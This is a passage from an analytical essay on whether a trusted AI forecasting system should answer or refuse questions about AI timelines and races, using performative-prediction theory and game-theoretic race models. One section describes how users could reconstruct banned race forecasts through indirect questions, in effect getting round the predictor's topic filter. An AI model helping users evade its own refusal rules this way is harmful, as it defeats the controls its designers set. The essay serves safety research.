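But the predictor's uncertainty can also make its estimate change gradually. Suppose the government will restrict chips at some threshold between 40 and 60 per cent, and the predictor assigns equal probability to every value in that range. As the announced figure rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the predictor's estimate of the resulting probability falls steadily from 80 to 20 per cent. An announcement of 50 per cent is then self-consistent, because the predictor gives the government an even chance of acting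 on it. This uncertainty doesn't help when more than one answer is already self-consistent. If the threshold for the rival's backers is equally uncertain, 20 and 80 per cent remain self-consistent, and 50 per cent becomes self-consistent as well.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a predictor can be calibrated even when reactions jump, if it can choose its announcements partly at random. If it knew that the government's threshold was exactly 50 per cent, it could toss a coin and announce either 50 per cent or very slightly less. The event would follow one announcement 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, so over many such cases the average announcement and the average outcome would both be about 50 per cent. Anyone who treated the two announcements as the same number would think the predictor well calibrated. Perdomo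 shows that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

His method also has to make many announcements and observe what follows. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many. That is practical for a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but not for predicting who will field a particular AI system first, because that question comes up only once.

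### The release rule in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a self-consistent answer as

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)).

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and *q* is the number that the Scaffold releases. The "do" marks an intervention, which means that the Predictor estimates what would happen if the Scaffold simply set the answer to *q*, and counts only the effects of the announcement. Without the intervention, the Predictor might treat its own imagined announcement as evidence. It could infer that an honest system would announce 80 per cent only if it had detected rapid progress by the rival, and raise its estimate for that reason alone.

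The Predictor thus has one estimate for each possible announcement. There may be several numbers that would be correct once announced, or none, but this is a problem only when the Scaffold chooses which number to release. If there are several, the Scaffold applies its audited criteria. If there are none, it can release the number that comes closest. In the case of the government with the known threshold, the closest is 50 per cent, but the Predictor estimates that the chance of the event after that announcement is 20 per cent, so the Scaffold would be releasing a number already expected to be wrong by 30 points.

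Besides predicted harm, the audited criteria may include the training objective, calibration on existing data and how closely the answer satisfies the condition above. In the example with the rival's backers, the answers of 20 and 80 per cent differ only in predicted harm. Both satisfy the condition exactly, and the existing data are the same whichever answer the Scaffold releases. The outcome of the race would therefore depend on how the designers had defined harm.

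The Scaffold then compares the risk of the harm that the designers have specified, *H*, with and without release. It does so on the scale of log-odds, where a probability *P* becomes ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)):

excess = log-odds of *H* if *q* is released − log-odds of *H* if the Scaffold abstains.

A negative excess counts as zero. The Scaffold withholds the number if the excess is at or above a threshold α, which the designers set. (One definition in the paper takes *q* to be the self-consistent answer, while the next writes it as the Predictor's plain estimate. The surrounding discussion favours the self-consistent reading.)

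Influence alone does not trigger refusal, because the formula does not measure how far the answer changes the probability of *y*. Let *H* be "some laboratory fields the system without finishing its safety tests", and suppose its probability is 5 per cent after an announcement of 20 per cent, 30 per cent after an announcement of 80 per cent, and 15 per cent after a refusal. A least-harm criterion picks 20 per cent. Announcing it makes *H* less likely than refusing would, so the excess is zero and the Scaffold releases the answer, even though the answer in effect decides the race. If 80 per cent were the only self-consistent answer, the excess would be about 0.89, and the Scaffold would withhold the answer with α at 0.5 but release it with α at 1.

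The use of log-odds matters for the harms that concern AI policy. An answer that doubles the risk of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent has an excess of 0.69, and one that raises the risk of some other harm from 30 to 45 per cent has an excess of 0.65. The rule treats them as nearly equal, although the second adds 150 times as much probability. This is cautious about rare disasters, which may be what the designers want, but a race forecast could fail the test because of a very small absolute risk, even though releasing it would have done a great deal of good.

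Repeated questions create the opposite problem, because each answer could fall below the threshold while their total effect was large. Governments would ask about a race every few months. If ten answers each added 0.3 to the log-odds of a harm that started at 1 per cent, and the effects added up, the probability of the harm would rise to about 17 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable releases may add up to an unacceptable risk. They require a separate check on the system as a whole and suggest dividing a fixed total of allowed risk among the releases.

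All of this relies on estimates of how people will react, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure those estimates are accurate. Heitzig points out that only the released answer can be checked against an outcome, and he leaves open how to estimate the outcomes of the others. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. It is not known whether lessons from such cases would carry over to a race between states.

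### What happens after a refusal

The release rule accounts for the effect of refusing, since one of the two terms in its formula is the probability of *H* after "noprediction". Heitzig also includes refusal among the possible outputs and gives it its own value of the reaction function. This value, the no-answer baseline, is the probability of the event in question if the predictor refuses to answer.

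In the example of the founder who asks about her startup's chance of success, an announcement of 10, 80 or 90 per cent would make that figure the actual chance. The 80 is unstable, because announcing a slightly different figure would move the actual chance even further from 80. If the machine refuses to answer, it avoids choosing among these three self-consistent answers, but the refusal produces a fourth result, a 40 per cent chance.

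The baseline exists because people who get no answer still have beliefs and act on them. As a rough assumption, suppose that they react to what they already believe just as they would to an announcement of the same number. For the three reaction functions above, the results are:

| Chance of the event after an announcement of *p* | Self-consistent answer | Chance after a refusal if readers believe 30% | Chance after a refusal if readers believe 80% |
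|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5*p* | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| 0.7 − 0.5*p* | 47% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.2 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | 20% or 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the first row, exaggerated rumours about the rival are partly self-fulfilling, and a refusal leaves them in place. An honest answer would reduce the chance of the event from 60 to 40 per cent. In the second row, refusal is worse than answering if the government is complacent. If the government is already alarmed, refusal is better (assuming the event is unwelcome), because an honest answer would reassure it and lead it to relax its controls. In the last row, the chance still ends up at either 20 or 80 per cent after a refusal, but rumour determines which.

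The assumption probably overstates the effect of existing beliefs, since people presumably react less to their own guesses than to a source they all trust. They also disagree, whereas a trusted announcement would move them together. Still, a government deciding whether to build refusal into the system has to compare what happens under each policy, including the rumours that come with refusal. A defender of refusal may be right that the predictor is not responsible for rumours it did not create, but they still belong in that comparison.

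Under the suggestion that the machine predict as though it had no effect on anything, it would report the baseline. Heitzig objects that the premise becomes false as soon as someone reads the result. In the second row, when readers initially put the chance of the event at 30 per cent, the baseline is 55 per cent, but if the predictor announces 55 per cent as its forecast, the chance falls to about 43 per cent. The 55 per cent figure remains true as a statement about what would have happened without the announcement, and readers who understood this might find it useful, but they could not treat it as a forecast.

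### What readers learn from silence

A refusal may change readers' beliefs if they know when the predictor refuses. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classic analyses of this inference in 1981. They considered a seller who knows the quality of her goods, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A seller whose goods rate 10 will prove it. Buyers then take silence to mean 9 at most, so a seller whose goods rate 9 gains by proving that too. The same reasoning applies at each lower rating, until buyers take silence to mean 1.

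A predictor that only follows a rule gains nothing by making a good impression, so these incentives do not apply to it. They would apply to laboratories if each could privately ask the predictor about its own safety and then choose whether to publish the answer. Laboratories with favorable answers would publish them, and everyone would assume the worst about those that did not.

The predictor's own silence can also reveal its forecast, just as silence meant "short" in the pause example. Suppose readers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival fields the system within two years. They expect the predictor's forecast to be 10 per cent (with probability 0.60), 20 per cent (0.25) or 60 per cent (0.15), which averages 20 per cent. The predictor refuses whenever its answer would shift their estimate by more than 20 percentage points. Only a forecast of 60 per cent would do that, so readers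 can infer the exact forecast from a refusal.

Refusals for other reasons would make a refusal less informative, since the user sees the same "noprediction" whatever the reason. If the predictor also refused 10 per cent of the harmless cases, for unrelated reasons, readers who saw a refusal would raise their estimate from 20 to 43 per cent. If it refused half of the harmless cases, they would raise it only to 25 per cent. Refusing can therefore hide the disruptive forecast fairly well, but only if the predictor also withholds many answers that it could safely give.

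Grossman and Milgrom's result also depends on buyers being sure the seller knows the quality. If she might not know, her silence is weaker evidence that the quality is low. People are unlikely to give a predictor the benefit of this doubt if they all regard it as highly capable.

The Scaffold's comparison with abstention should in principle allow for what readers infer from a refusal, but this can make the rule unstable. Suppose that releasing an alarming forecast puts the probability of *H* at 30 per cent. If readers expect the predictor to withhold alarming forecasts, a refusal also puts it at 30 per cent, so the excess is zero and the Scaffold releases the forecast. But once readers learn that the Scaffold releases alarming forecasts, they stop inferring anything from a refusal. The probability of *H* after a refusal is then 15 per cent and the excess is 0.89, which is above an α of 0.5,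 so the Scaffold withholds the forecast. No policy of always releasing or always withholding is stable here if readers understand it. Keeping the rule secret would help, but Bengio and colleagues want its criteria to be explicit and audited, and a rival would be foolish to trust a predictor whose rule for refusing it could not inspect.

### Refusing by a fixed list of topics

A defender of refusal can reply that the predictor should refuse every timeline and race question, whatever its forecast, so that a refusal reveals nothing about the forecast. In the example above, readers' estimate would stay at 20 per cent. This is a strong reply, and it explains why someone might prefer a crude ban to the Scaffold's more discriminating rule.

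The drawback of a ban is that readers also lose the forecasts of 10 and 20 per cent, which made up 85 per cent of the cases and would have caused little disruption. Some of those forecasts would have been useful. For example, a government that restricts chip exports when the risk is above 15 per cent would restrict them at its present estimate of 20 per cent, but not after seeing a forecast of 10. A ban also leaves every exaggerated rumour in the table of baselines uncorrected.

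A list is also hard to enforce against someone who asks indirectly. A user could request the probability that the rival fields the system or that a fair coin lands heads. If the answer is 70 per cent, the forecast for the rival must be 40 per cent. A filter could catch that question, but it would be harder to catch questions about the rival's electricity use next year, its chip orders, or whether its government will call an emergency meeting, all of which a grid operator or a supplier could reasonably ask. To stop a determined user from reconstructing the race forecast, the list would have to cover much of the economy around AI, and more legitimate questions would go unanswered as it grew.

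The list of refused topics reveals the least about the forecasts if its writers settle it before they see any. If they add a topic later, readers will suspect that a forecast prompted the change, so the addition becomes a signal like any other refusal. Some additions are likely, though, because nobody can foresee every question that will matter in a race.

A ban also may not stop the forecast from being made. Unless the ban blocks the question before it reaches the Predictor, the Predictor may still produce a number for the Scaffold to withhold, and anyone who can read the Predictor's output directly may learn it. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the operators would have turned a public prediction into a private one, which would still affect events if anyone who saw it acted on it. A laboratory that ran its own copy could lift the ban for itself and learn how far ahead it was, while its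 rivals kept guessing.

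## What models of technology races say about sharing forecasts

If a trusted predictor announces that laboratory A is three months ahead of laboratory B, both laboratories learn it, and each knows that the other has learned it. Game theorists have modeled a similar situation, in which competitors race to build a dangerous technology with varying knowledge of each other's capabilities. Their models don't include a predictor, so applying them here requires assuming that an answer makes capabilities public and a refusal leaves them private.

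### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the simplest version:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
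- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety, but a less capable team can easily overtake a more capable one by cutting safety if µ is small.

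Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which makes its expected payoff roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ / *e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ / *e*, up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

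If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x* / (1 + *e*), again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take risks that strong teams avoid. Since the stronger team wins, a disaster is likely only when both are weak. If the teams don't know their own capabilities either, both choose µ / 2*e*, because neither has any reason to think it is behind.

These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give for some sample values:

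| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

With two bitter rivals and µ at 3, publishing capabilities doubles the risk, because the teams are more often close in capability than both weak. But when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, publication lowers the risk. With five teams, publication adds only four percentage points to a risk that is already high.

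In the model, complete ignorance of capabilities is always the safest case. This case could apply to real laboratories, even though they know what they have built. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an AI team may know its staff and equipment very well and still not know its capability in the relevant sense, because nobody knows how hard the problem is or which route leads to a solution.

A timeline answer would supply some of that knowledge, even if the predictor refused every race question. If the predictor said that a certain amount of computation would probably be enough for automated AI research, each laboratory could compare that figure with its own plans and with what it knew of its rivals' chip orders. It could then judge where it stands in the race, and in this model that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

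### When luck can beat a small lead

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one, and the case against sharing information depends heavily on it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

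where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 per cent at *m* = 6 and 88 per cent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Making capabilities public now has two opposite effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning, while states that turn out to be close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the net effect for a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public information is the most dangerous case only when *m* is above 6. Below that, private information is more dangerous, except when *m* is near zero and nobody takes any risk in either case. They also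 proved that a race in which states don't know anyone's capabilities, even their own, is always at least as safe as one with private information.

Lower decisiveness helps most when capabilities are public, because the dangerous contests are then between near equals. A small cut in safety can turn an even race into a near-certain win when decisiveness is high, but barely improves a state's chances when it is low, so both states stop cutting safety. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they expect to be behind, and they change their behaviour more slowly as decisiveness falls.

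At a decisiveness of 6, which is fairly high, a lead of 0.5, about a third of the whole range of capabilities, wins 95 per cent of the time. But the figure of 6 is specific to one pair of values for µ and enmity, so it can't be carried over to AI. Publishing capabilities also doesn't necessarily do much harm when decisiveness is above 6. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of just under 50 per cent whether capabilities are private or public.

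Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how quickly competitors expect progress and how certain they are about what it requires. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the bomb would take. It then spent heavily to speed up the work and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

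This suggests that the answer to a timeline question can change how dangerous it is to answer a race question. If a trusted predictor said that the timeline was short and detailed what was still missing, laboratories would be surer that extra effort would win. That would raise the decisiveness they perceive and make it more dangerous to tell them who is ahead. A long or very uncertain timeline would do the reverse. A predictor might therefore do little harm by answering either question alone but a good deal by answering both.

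The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one race for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public capabilities. Their examples include the space race after Sputnik for a small gap with public capabilities, South Africa's secret nuclear programme for a small gap with private ones, and the missile gap for a large gap that was misjudged because capabilities were private. These cases illustrate the model, but one of each kind isn't enough to test it, and the space race was, as they acknowledge, probably less dangerous than many other technology races. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results while still investing in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They also warned readers against relying too much on any single model, including their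 own.

Both models assume that a competitor that learns it is far behind can only give up or cut safety. That assumption is especially doubtful when the competitors are states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race for superintelligence that would give the winner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose such a race might attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival finished. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win. An answer showing a wide gap could therefore start a war, even though it calms the race in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Laboratories in the same country don't face that danger, so the case for telling them about a wide gap is stronger.

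### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In the models discussed so far, all public information is true and everyone believes it. Real laboratories would doubt much of what a competitor told them, especially a warning that they should all slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

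Each laboratory will act only when the risk is very high, because it fears losing its place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. And if a laboratory discloses selectively to make a danger look more severe, its rival stops trusting the evidence it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

Distrust can make a warning much less persuasive. Suppose laboratory B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next generation of systems is dangerous. An honest laboratory A would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A manipulative laboratory A would always issue one. If B thinks A is equally likely to be honest or manipulative, a warning raises B's estimate only from 10 to 15 per cent. If B knew A was honest, the same warning would raise it to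 47 per cent.

A predictor that both laboratories trusted could supply the credibility that competitors lack, though this is an inference, since the ICML model has no third party in it. Both laboratories would have to receive the predictor's answers, whatever they turned out to be. Otherwise, laboratory A could question it privately and publish only the alarming answers, which would again be selective disclosure. Laboratory B might also trust an answer more if it could put the same question to its own copy of the predictor.

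Credibility would not solve the other problem either. If B will act only when it puts the danger above 60 per cent, because acting could make it lose the race, an estimate of 47 per cent won't change its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion about "warning shots", accidents that are serious but not fatal to humanity. In that model, an accident makes everyone think AI is more dangerous but hardly reduces the pressure to deploy first, because the winner takes nearly everything. It can speed up the race if a competitor rates its own chances above its rival's. An accident slows the race only if it leads to something that changes the rewards, such as liability for the damage.

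A model of competing firms by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn supports the same conclusion. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that firms in the model may keep racing even when the expected value of AGI has become negative. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. An answer about how dangerous AI is would not stop such firms, but they do slow down when a rival credibly commits to working more slowly and safely. A predictor could help if it gave a high probability that the rival would keep its word, which would require answering a race question.

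### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Competitors can reward a rival for holding back if they watch each other over several years, but not if each chooses its safety level only once, as in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. Repeated interaction greatly changes the value of information, and it is the relevant case for the 2026 proposals to slow AI development jointly.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low enough, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown, because each does better by racing. If the risk is high enough, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not, because a firm could gain by departing from it. In between,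 both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a lag, when the rival deploys them. A firm that secretly breaks the slowdown can build up a lead during the lag. If safety research moves at half speed, a firm that hides its work for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the risk is too low, the slowdown fails however short the lag is. At moderate risk, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, and at high risk, it can last with any lag. They conclude that firms may benefit from admitting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, who can see capabilities before deployment.

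A trusted predictor could do part of the same job by estimating a rival's hidden capabilities from other evidence, though it would presumably be less reliable than an on-site evaluator. In the strategy that sustains the slowdown at moderate risk, a firm that finds evidence of cheating races from then on, so a single false alarm could end the slowdown. If the predictor wrongly reported cheating 2 per cent of the time and the firms asked every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years would be 33 per cent. Firms that relied on it would need a more forgiving response than the one in the model.

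Faster news can also do harm, even when it is true. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart development once they stop. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is very low, both firms race until disaster strikes. With more trust, they can stop at the same time, provided neither is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation because the wait for confirmation is shorter.

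In one numerical example, the odds that a rival is willing to stop are 0.09 to 1, or about 8 per cent. If the unit of time is a year, the firms can stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. When it takes between roughly seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A predictor that only cut the delay from three years to one would therefore make matters worse, because the firms could no longer stop together.

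The example also separates two race questions that a list of banned topics would treat alike. Answering "Has laboratory B stopped?" affects how quickly news travels. Answering "Would laboratory B stop if laboratory A did?" affects trust. In this model, a favourable answer to the second question can make it possible to stop where both firms would otherwise race, and an unfavourable one could remove that possibility. Katzke and Futerman similarly describe the race between states as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the other will. A forecast of either restraint or racing could then come true if both states believed it.

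Sharing forecasts is different from sharing research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing laboratories would get through the dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and that a common rule on how they divide their research would extend it to 69 months. They would also slow to that coordinated pace if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. A forecast that laboratory A is ahead would not slow them in this way, because laboratory B would learn that it needs to catch up without gaining the means to do so.

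### One predictor, one set of errors

If every laboratory and government consults the same predictor, they will all make the same mistakes when it is wrong. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin present an economic model relevant to this worry in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In the model, a large number of people each want their actions to match both an unknown fact and what everyone else does. Each person has a private estimate of the fact with an independent error, and everyone sees the same public estimate.

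The public estimate is useful twice over, because it says something about the fact and also helps each person guess what the others will do. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β that of each private one (precision is one divided by the variance of the error), and let *r*, between 0 and 1, measure how much people care about matching each other. The weight on the public estimate is

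α / (α + β(1 − *r*)).

If the two estimates are equally precise and *r* is 0.75, people give 80 per cent weight to the public one, although accuracy alone would justify 50 per cent.

Because of this overreaction, a more precise public estimate can make people's actions less accurate on average. Morris and Shin showed that this happens when *r* is above one half and

β / α > 1 / ((2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)).

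Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the condition is very hard to meet. The right-hand side has a minimum of 8, when *r* is 0.75, so private information would have to be more than eight times as precise as public information. Central banks' announcements had prompted the debate, and Svensson thought it very unlikely that the banks were so much worse informed than their audiences.

Svensson's figure applies to slightly improving an existing public estimate, whereas refusal removes the estimate altogether. In the same model, having a public estimate is worse than having none if α / β is below 2*r* − 1. When *r* is 0.75, this requires private information to be more than twice as precise as the predictor, a much easier condition to meet than eight times. If private information were four times as precise, answering would raise the average squared error by a quarter. But a predictor at least as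 precise as its readers' own information always reduces that error, however much they care about matching each other. Laboratories may well know more than the predictor about their own systems, but they are less likely to know more about their rivals.

This addresses only part of the worry, since the average error doesn't show whether people err together. With equal precision and *r* at 0.75 again, the predictor's answers reduce the average squared error by 32 per cent, but 94 per cent of the remaining error is one everyone makes in the same direction. Without the predictor, all of the error would be independent.

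Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on how many mistakes it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose two laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a system safe to launch, and one bad launch is enough. If their errors are independent, the chance of a disaster is 19 per cent. If both rely on one predictor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance is 10 per cent. Now suppose two regulators review each launch, each with a 10 per cent chance of missing a danger, and a disaster happens only if both miss it. The chance is 1 per cent if their errors are independent and 10 per cent if they share a predictor. A shared predictor is therefore a greater risk for institutions meant to check each other than for laboratories that could each cause a disaster alone.

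Morris and Shin also assume that matching others' actions has no value to society as a whole. But coordination has considerable value when laboratories are deciding whether to slow down together, so their model probably understates the benefit of a shared forecast in that case.

### Answering everyone, no one or only the asker

The models disagree because they differ about what competitors can do with an answer. They imply roughly the following for a predictor whose answers everyone believes:

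| Model | Favours answering everyone | Favours refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Low enmity, and capability counts for little | High enmity, and capability counts for much |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck plays a large part in who wins | A small lead almost guarantees victory |
| *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | Laboratories don't believe each other's warnings | Someone could choose which answers come out |
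| Fudenberg and Koh, on hidden capabilities | Middling risk, and rivals can respond to cheating | False alarms are common |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on trust | The answer raises trust, or news already travels fast | The answer speeds up slow news while trust is low |
| Morris and Shin | The predictor knows at least as much as its readers | Readers know much more than the predictor |

A trusted predictor is most clearly right to refuse everyone late in a close, hostile race, when a small lead decides the outcome and nobody can make or verify an agreement. Earlier in the race, or where rivals can reward each other's restraint, refusing withholds information that would make the race safer.

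None of these race models covers the case where only one competitor receives an answer, but the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues allow a rough calculation. In a race between two teams, with enmity at 1 and µ at 3, each team knows only its own capability until one secretly asks the predictor for the other's. That team can then work out its rival's score and choose the highest safety level that still wins. It wins 72 per cent of races instead of 50, and the risk of disaster rises from 15 to 20 per cent. The risk would be 30 per cent if both teams knew each other's capability.

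A secret answer therefore adds less danger than a public one in this example, but it favors the asker, whose expected payoff rises from 0.43 to 0.56 while its rival's falls from 0.43 to 0.24. A rival that suspected this would change its own plans and have little reason to keep treating the predictor as a neutral source, so answering a single competitor undermines the trust that makes the answer valuable. A legislature drafting a compute threshold is a better recipient for a private answer because it isn't trying to win the race, provided that it can keep the answer from the laboratories it regulates.

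## Answers between a full forecast and a refusal

A predictor that withholds a full forecast could still answer a narrower question, give a range instead of a number, or tell only some people. Each of these might keep much of the forecast's value while causing less distortion, so the harm from refusing depends on how good they are. In the pause example, a full answer cut the government's expected loss from 30 to 11.2. If a restricted answer would cut it to 15, the full forecast would reduce the loss by only 3.8 more, but an outright refusal would leave the loss 15 higher than the restricted answer would. Defenders of refusal therefore have to show that restricted answers are also too dangerous, and defenders of full forecasts have to show that the further reduction of 3.8 is worth the extra distortion.

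### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

A user can ask how likely an event is on the assumption that nobody ever reads the answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design that gives a machine an incentive to answer such questions truthfully. The system occasionally hides the machine's answer from everyone, at random, and an automated judge waits for the outcome and rewards the machine for accuracy. When people do see the answer, the machine gets no reward. It is therefore rewarded only for predicting what happens when nobody reads the answer, and gains nothing by influencing readers.

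Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company after publication. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

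A counterfactual question asks what would happen if nobody read the answer. It has only one correct answer, so the predictor can't choose between self-consistent ones, but readers can still react to the answer it gives. In the case where the rival's backers would pay only after a forecast of 50 per cent or more, rumour determined whether the chance of success after a refusal was 20 or 80 per cent. The counterfactual answer would be that same figure, and it would still be correct after the backers had read it. The predictor would therefore confirm whichever outcome rumour had led to, without having chosen it.

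Heitzig's objection, that the premise is false once someone reads the answer, matters more for some decisions than for others. A government deciding whether it must act needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people asking about risks want predictions that will defeat themselves. The pause example defined a short timeline as one that holds if development continues at its present pace, so a counterfactual answer is close to what that government needs. Such an answer is less useful to a laboratory wondering whether its rival will keep to a joint pause, because the forecast ignores the fact that the rival will have read it too.

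Hiding real answers would also be politically awkward. A government that had agreed to it would sometimes have to time a pause without the forecast, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that it must not then ask a second machine the same question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by erasing answers only in the machine's model of the world. Scientist AI would not need to erase real answers either, because its training never rewards an answer after release.

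But the predictor then has to assume that nobody will read its answer, even though its data come from a world in which people may consult it constantly. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the assumption contradicts the training data, any probability can appear valid. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the imagined world might contain other predictors whose answers affect events, and concludes that the predictor should base its predictions only on worlds without powerful AI systems. A timeline question cannot meet that condition, because it asks when such systems will exist.

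### One forecast for each policy

A legislature choosing a compute threshold could ask for a conditional forecast, with one probability for each threshold it is considering. Suppose the predictor puts the chance that a dangerous model falls outside the law by the end of 2029 at 8 per cent with a threshold of 10^25 operations, 20 per cent with 10^26 and 45 per cent with 10^27. The legislature can weigh these figures against the burden on developers without asking when dangerous AI will arrive. Central banks publish similar forecasts, based on an assumed path for interest rates.

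A conditional forecast can also be correct where no single number would be. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a large wave above one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. A high forecast is wrong because it triggers the distancing that prevents the wave, and a low one is wrong because the wave goes ahead. But the forecast "a wave without distancing, no wave with it" remains correct after policymakers have read it.

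*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for AI risk on the same grounds. It adds that some of the wide disagreement about the risk may come from unstated conditions, with one person assuming strict regulation and another assuming none.

The Covid pair works because the forecast affects the wave only through distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if someone knows only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. In a race, a condition on the government's own policy seldom blocks every route. The forecast "if we pause for a year, the rival will catch up with probability 60 per cent" also reaches the rival, which may speed up after reading it. To block that route, the predictor would have to include the rival's response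 in the condition, and perhaps investors' response too. Covering four pause dates, three responses by the rival and two levels of investment would take 24 forecasts, and the government controls only the date.

The predictor must also treat the policy, like its own announcement, as an intervention and not as evidence. Governments are more likely to pause after seeing alarming signs, so a predictor that treated a pause as evidence of danger could make a useful pause look harmful.

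A conditional forecast may contain a timeline answer. If one condition is "no government acts", the figure attached to it is effectively a timeline forecast, and investors will read it as one. A ban on timeline questions would therefore have to exclude many conditional forecasts too. But conditional forecasts don't predict which policy governments will choose, so a laboratory planning for the actual future still has to guess which one.

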